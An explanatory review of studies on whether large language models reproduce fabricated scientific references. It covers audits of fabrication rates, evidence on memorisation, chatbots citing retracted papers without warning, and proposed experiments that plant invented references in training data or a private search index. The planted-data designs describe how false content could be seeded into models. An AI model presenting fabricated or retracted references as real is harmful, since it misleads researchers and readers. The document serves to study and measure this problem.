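The most direct test is *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by the team behind the *Lancet* audit. The team took 69 passages from published biomedical papers and replaced one reference in each with a placeholder. In 50 passages the missing reference was a fabrication the team had already found in print, and in the other 19 it was real. They asked 26 models from eight developers, released between March 2023 and May 2026, to supply the complete reference without web search.

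The researchers looked up every title in four indexes and checked close matches by hand. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched no indexed paper, which the researchers counted as fabricated. Another 30.9% named a real paper with a DOI or PubMed number that led to it, 12.0% named a real paper without a correct identifier, and the model declined to answer in 1.7%.

The fabricated share ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model. Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests, and 21.3% of the references it supplied were fabricated. The fabricated share was 35.3% for the five models first released in 2026. When models named a real paper with a working identifier, the author list was still wrong about half the time, usually because the first author was right but the co-authors were invented.

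The models rarely repeated the published fabrications, and the references they fabricated were generally new. Each of the 50 passages contained the text that surrounded a fabrication in print, so a model that had memorised the fabrication should have reproduced it. The average similarity between the models' titles and the published fabrications was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers overlapped in only 0.1% of cases.

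Naser's results also suggest that models invent false titles afresh. He gave ten models the same requests three times each and looked up the titles they returned. Of the titles that a model gave in only one of the three runs, 28.6% matched an indexed work, compared with 88.9% of titles that recurred. Of the titles that at least three models gave, 95.6% matched. Memorised fabrications should recur as real works do, so few of the false titles are likely to have been memorised. The other 4.4% of titles that at least three models gave would be a good place to look for memorised fabrications, though some are probably real works that the indexes lack.

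### What the test leaves open

These results are good evidence that most fabricated references are not copies of published ones, but weaker evidence that copying never happens. The 24,518 responses came from repeated runs on the same passages, so they test only 50 published fabrications. If the models had memorised 1% of all published fabrications, a random sample of 50 would include none of the memorised ones 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61). Even if no model had reproduced any of the 50, the true share memorised could be as high as 6%.

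An average similarity can also hide a few exact copies. Unrelated titles do not score zero, because they share letters and common words. If they scored 0.33 on average, then an overall average of 0.34 would leave room for exact copies in about 1.5% of responses:

(0.34 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.015

The share of nearly identical titles would be a better measure. Identifiers are a poor substitute because models often get them wrong even for real papers. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, earlier studies consistently found that titles were the most accurate field and DOIs the least.

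Many of the models cannot have encountered most of the fabrications. The *Lancet* audit covered papers up to February 2026 and found the highest rate of fabricated references in the newest ones. But a model's training text ends months before its release. Niimi gives a cutoff of June 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the models from 2023 must have earlier cutoffs. The average of 0.34 therefore includes models that could not have memorised a given fabrication. Comparing each model's cutoff with each fabrication's publication date would identify them. Models released since the test may have more of the fabrications in their training text.

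Other researchers can't easily do this comparison. Topaz and colleagues plan to publish their prompts and aggregated results, but not the passages or full outputs, because these could identify the papers that contain fabricated references.

### How many copies a model needs

A model trained on a fabricated reference may not learn it. aarontay thinks models are unlikely to repeat false references from their training text because each reference is such a tiny fraction of that text, but he knew of no study that had tested this.

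In Niimi's experiment, GPT-4.1 began to recall real references at about 90 citations, which gives a rough idea of how often a fabricated reference would have to be cited before a model repeated it. Most fabricated references probably appear in only one or a few papers. Even the nonexistent paper that aarontay traced has only 43 citations in Google Scholar. A model is probably less likely to recall it than a real paper with 43 citations, which also has an abstract, a full text and perhaps some blog posts that repeat its title.

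However, Niimi asked for any five recent papers on a topic, which is a harder test of memory than completing a passage the model was trained on. The threshold could be much lower if the prompt were the original passage.

Studies that follow models through training also find that repetition matters. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it, and that this relationship appears early in training. However, *LMEnt* (2025) found that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns. Its models kept learning and forgetting facts throughout training, and they learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps. So the date of a model's final training text could matter as well as the number of copies.

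Some researchers train models on invented facts, which a model cannot have picked up elsewhere. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserts fictional passages into the training text and measures how much each exposure raises the probability the model assigns to the facts. In *FictionalQA* (2025), training on fictional events made models better at answering questions about them, although some of the gain may have come from learning the general style of the fictional material rather than individual facts. Models did not necessarily learn a fact fastest from its shortest and plainest statement. If the same is true of references, models may learn about a nonexistent paper more easily when several articles discuss its supposed findings than when it appears only in their bibliographies.

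### Errors that models seem to have learned

At least one piece of scientific nonsense seems to have entered models through training. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s. The software used to digitise them joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase reappeared in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, apparently through a mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025 it was in 22 papers.

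Snoswell and colleagues gave several models extracts from the original papers and recorded how they continued the text. The early models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase. GPT-3 consistently did, as did later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers concluded from what is known of the models' training data that GPT-3 had most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl.

GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when the known sources were the two scans and the two Iranian papers, so a few documents may have been enough for it to learn the phrase. But nobody knows how many copies of those documents Common Crawl held. GPT-3 was also far larger than GPT-2, so it might have memorized the phrase better even from the same text. A model that continues an extract from a badly scanned paper with the phrase would not necessarily use it when someone asks about microscopes. A fabricated reference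 is much longer than three words, so a model has more details to get wrong.

Errors in European Union laws are a useful comparison because they are well documented and probably have many more copies than published fabrications. Gracia wrote 59 questions about officially corrected passages and put them to five models without web search. In 57% of the 295 answers, the models gave neither the original nor the corrected version. Of the 127 answers that gave one of the two, 57 (45%) gave the erroneous original. For example, all five models said that a certain food packaging test was optional, as the law first stated, although the correction makes it mandatory.

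A rate of 45% is close to what guessing between the two versions would produce, and there were no questions about uncorrected passages for comparison. Gracia also tried to connect the errors to a particular corpus by comparing a model trained on a legal dataset that contained the erroneous versions with the model it had been built from. He expected the legal model to favour the errors at least five percentage points more often, but it favoured them in 53.0% of 1,602 pairs and the original model in 54.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison could have missed an effect because the original model had learned from web text, which may have included the same laws.

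### What chatbots find when they search

With web search, a single page may be enough, as when ChatGPT accepted aarontay's nonexistent paper because another article cited it.

In a larger test, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg invented "bixonimania", an eyelid condition supposedly linked to screen use. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she mentioned it in blogs and described it in preprints from a nonexistent university. The preprints stated that they were made up and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their lab. Chatbots still suggested the disease to users with matching symptoms, though only after ruling out more common causes. A peer-reviewed article then cited a preprint and described bixonimania as an emerging condition.

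Thunström had expected so few mentions to have no effect. She attributes the result partly to training and partly to chatbots' access to live information, but does not separate the two. Asking the same questions with search turned off would have helped distinguish them, as would testing a model whose training text ended before she wrote the blogs.

Tools that search a scholarly database can prevent most fabricated references by not letting the model write the references itself. In the design that aarontay describes, each retrieved passage has an identifier, and the model cites only the identifier. A separate program checks that the identifier belongs to a retrieved document, then fills in the author, title and journal from the database. He cites a 2023 thesis in which early tools of this kind, including Elicit and SciSpace, did not fabricate references. Rao and Callison-Burch's tool similarly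 fetches the full record from an online service instead of relying on the model's memory.

This design doesn't stop a model from misrepresenting what a paper found. A wholly fabricated paper would also pass the check if the database lists it.

### Retracted papers as a test

Researchers have run few tests of search tools on fabricated papers, but several on retracted ones. Retracted papers are only a partial substitute, because most were written by people and some contain honest errors. Tests on them still show whether a tool warns users about a real document they should no longer rely on.

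In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. Elicit used five of the papers in its answers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, including publishers and Retraction Watch. When the magazine repeated the test in August, Consensus cited five of the papers.

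Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested the free versions of nine tools in mid-2025. They asked five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, including two directly about the retraction. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. None of the three tools designed for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) answered all five correctly for any paper. When the questions asked only for an overview or a list of relevant articles, the tools included the retracted paper without a warning in two to eight of the 15 cases.

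A tool can score well in such tests simply because it fails to find the retracted paper. Labenbacher and colleagues counted an overview as correct if it left out the retracted paper for any reason. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested chatbots with 93 questions based on retracted stem-cell papers. 74 of ChatGPT's answers relied on retracted work, compared with 53 of Grok 3's and one of DeepSeek's. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind the question, so DeepSeek's low count is weak evidence that it avoids retracted work.

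General web search can sometimes identify retracted papers better than a scholarly database, because it can also find news of the retraction. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, a post on the aarontay blog, Tay tested AI research tools on a widely publicised retracted paper about mentorship. The web-based research modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity flagged the retraction, as did two academic tools. Several other academic tools, including scite and Undermind, summarised the paper without a warning. Web search would find less news about less famous retractions.

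Without outside information, a model has little basis for recognizing that a text has been retracted or corrected. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, Thelwall and colleagues submitted 217 retracted or otherwise questioned articles to ChatGPT 30 times each, and none of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a problem. In Gracia's study of EU law, models shown the original and corrected passages side by side chose the corrected one 53% of the time. When he added the dates and marked which passage was the correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99% of the time.

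*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for AI research tools:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning / all citations that support a claim)

One such paper among 20 supporting citations gives a score of 0.95. Most questions involve no retracted work, so an average over ordinary questions will look reassuring however the tool handles retracted papers. According to the paper, the score is therefore most informative on contested or fraud-prone topics.

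Better retraction data would solve only part of the problem with fabrications. Consensus could improve because publishers and Retraction Watch had already recorded the retractions. But publishers have not acted on most papers with fabricated references, and many fabrications remain undetected.

### A before-and-after experiment

To test whether training on a published fabrication makes a model repeat it, researchers need to know which models were trained on it. They could start with confirmed fabricated references, find out when each first appeared, and search dated corpora for every copy. Open models such as Olmo 3 suit this test because outsiders can examine their training text. The search has to cover the final, filtered training text because some pipelines remove reference lists.

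The researchers would then compare two models of the same size and design, one trained on text from before the fabrications appeared and one on text that includes them. Olmo 3 could serve as the earlier model because the web pages and PDFs in its training data stop in December 2024, before most of the known cases. The later model could be a successor to Olmo 3 or a copy of it trained further on newer papers. Training a second copy on the same amount of new text without the fabrications would show whether the extra training alone changed the results.

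Researchers would also need invented references that nobody has published, to measure how often a model produces a given title by chance. A third model could write these for the same passages, since either of the two models under test would probably reproduce its own inventions more often. The table illustrates the comparison with hypothetical reproduction rates.

| References | Earlier model | Later model |
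|---|---|---|
| Published fabrications | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Unpublished inventions | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The rate for published fabrications rises by 1.1 percentage points, but the rate for unpublished ones also rises, by 0.3 points, which training on them cannot explain. The estimated effect of publication is the difference, 0.8 points.

Detecting such small effects takes far more than 50 fabrications. If the later model reproduced 1% of the published references and 0.1% of the unpublished ones, having an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 1,100 references of each kind. The *Lancet* audit's 4,046 fabricated references would be enough if at least 28% of them were in the later corpus.

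The test should cover recognition as well as recall. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that the two abilities emerge at different points in training, so a model that never writes a fabricated reference might still accept it as real. Researchers could show the model a published fabrication beside an unpublished one and ask which paper exists. They would have to show each pair in both orders, because the larger models in Gracia's study chose the second option 82% to 95% of the time when the passages had no labels.

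Fabrications that many papers repeat may also be the most plausible ones, which models would generate most often anyway. To solve this problem, researchers could write several thousand new references and randomly insert each one into an open model's training data 0, 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) uses a similar approach for real facts, saving copies of its models throughout training and measuring recall against the number of times each fact has appeared so far. The experiment with fabricated references would show whether one copy has any effect, and whether the threshold is near Niimi's 90 citations.

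The search route needs a separate experiment, in which the same chatbot answers the same questions using a private copy of a search index. Half of the questions, chosen at random, would have a fabricated record in their search results. Some of those records could include a correction notice, to test whether the chatbot uses it. A private index would keep the fabrications off the public web, where other authors could cite them, as happened with bixonimania.
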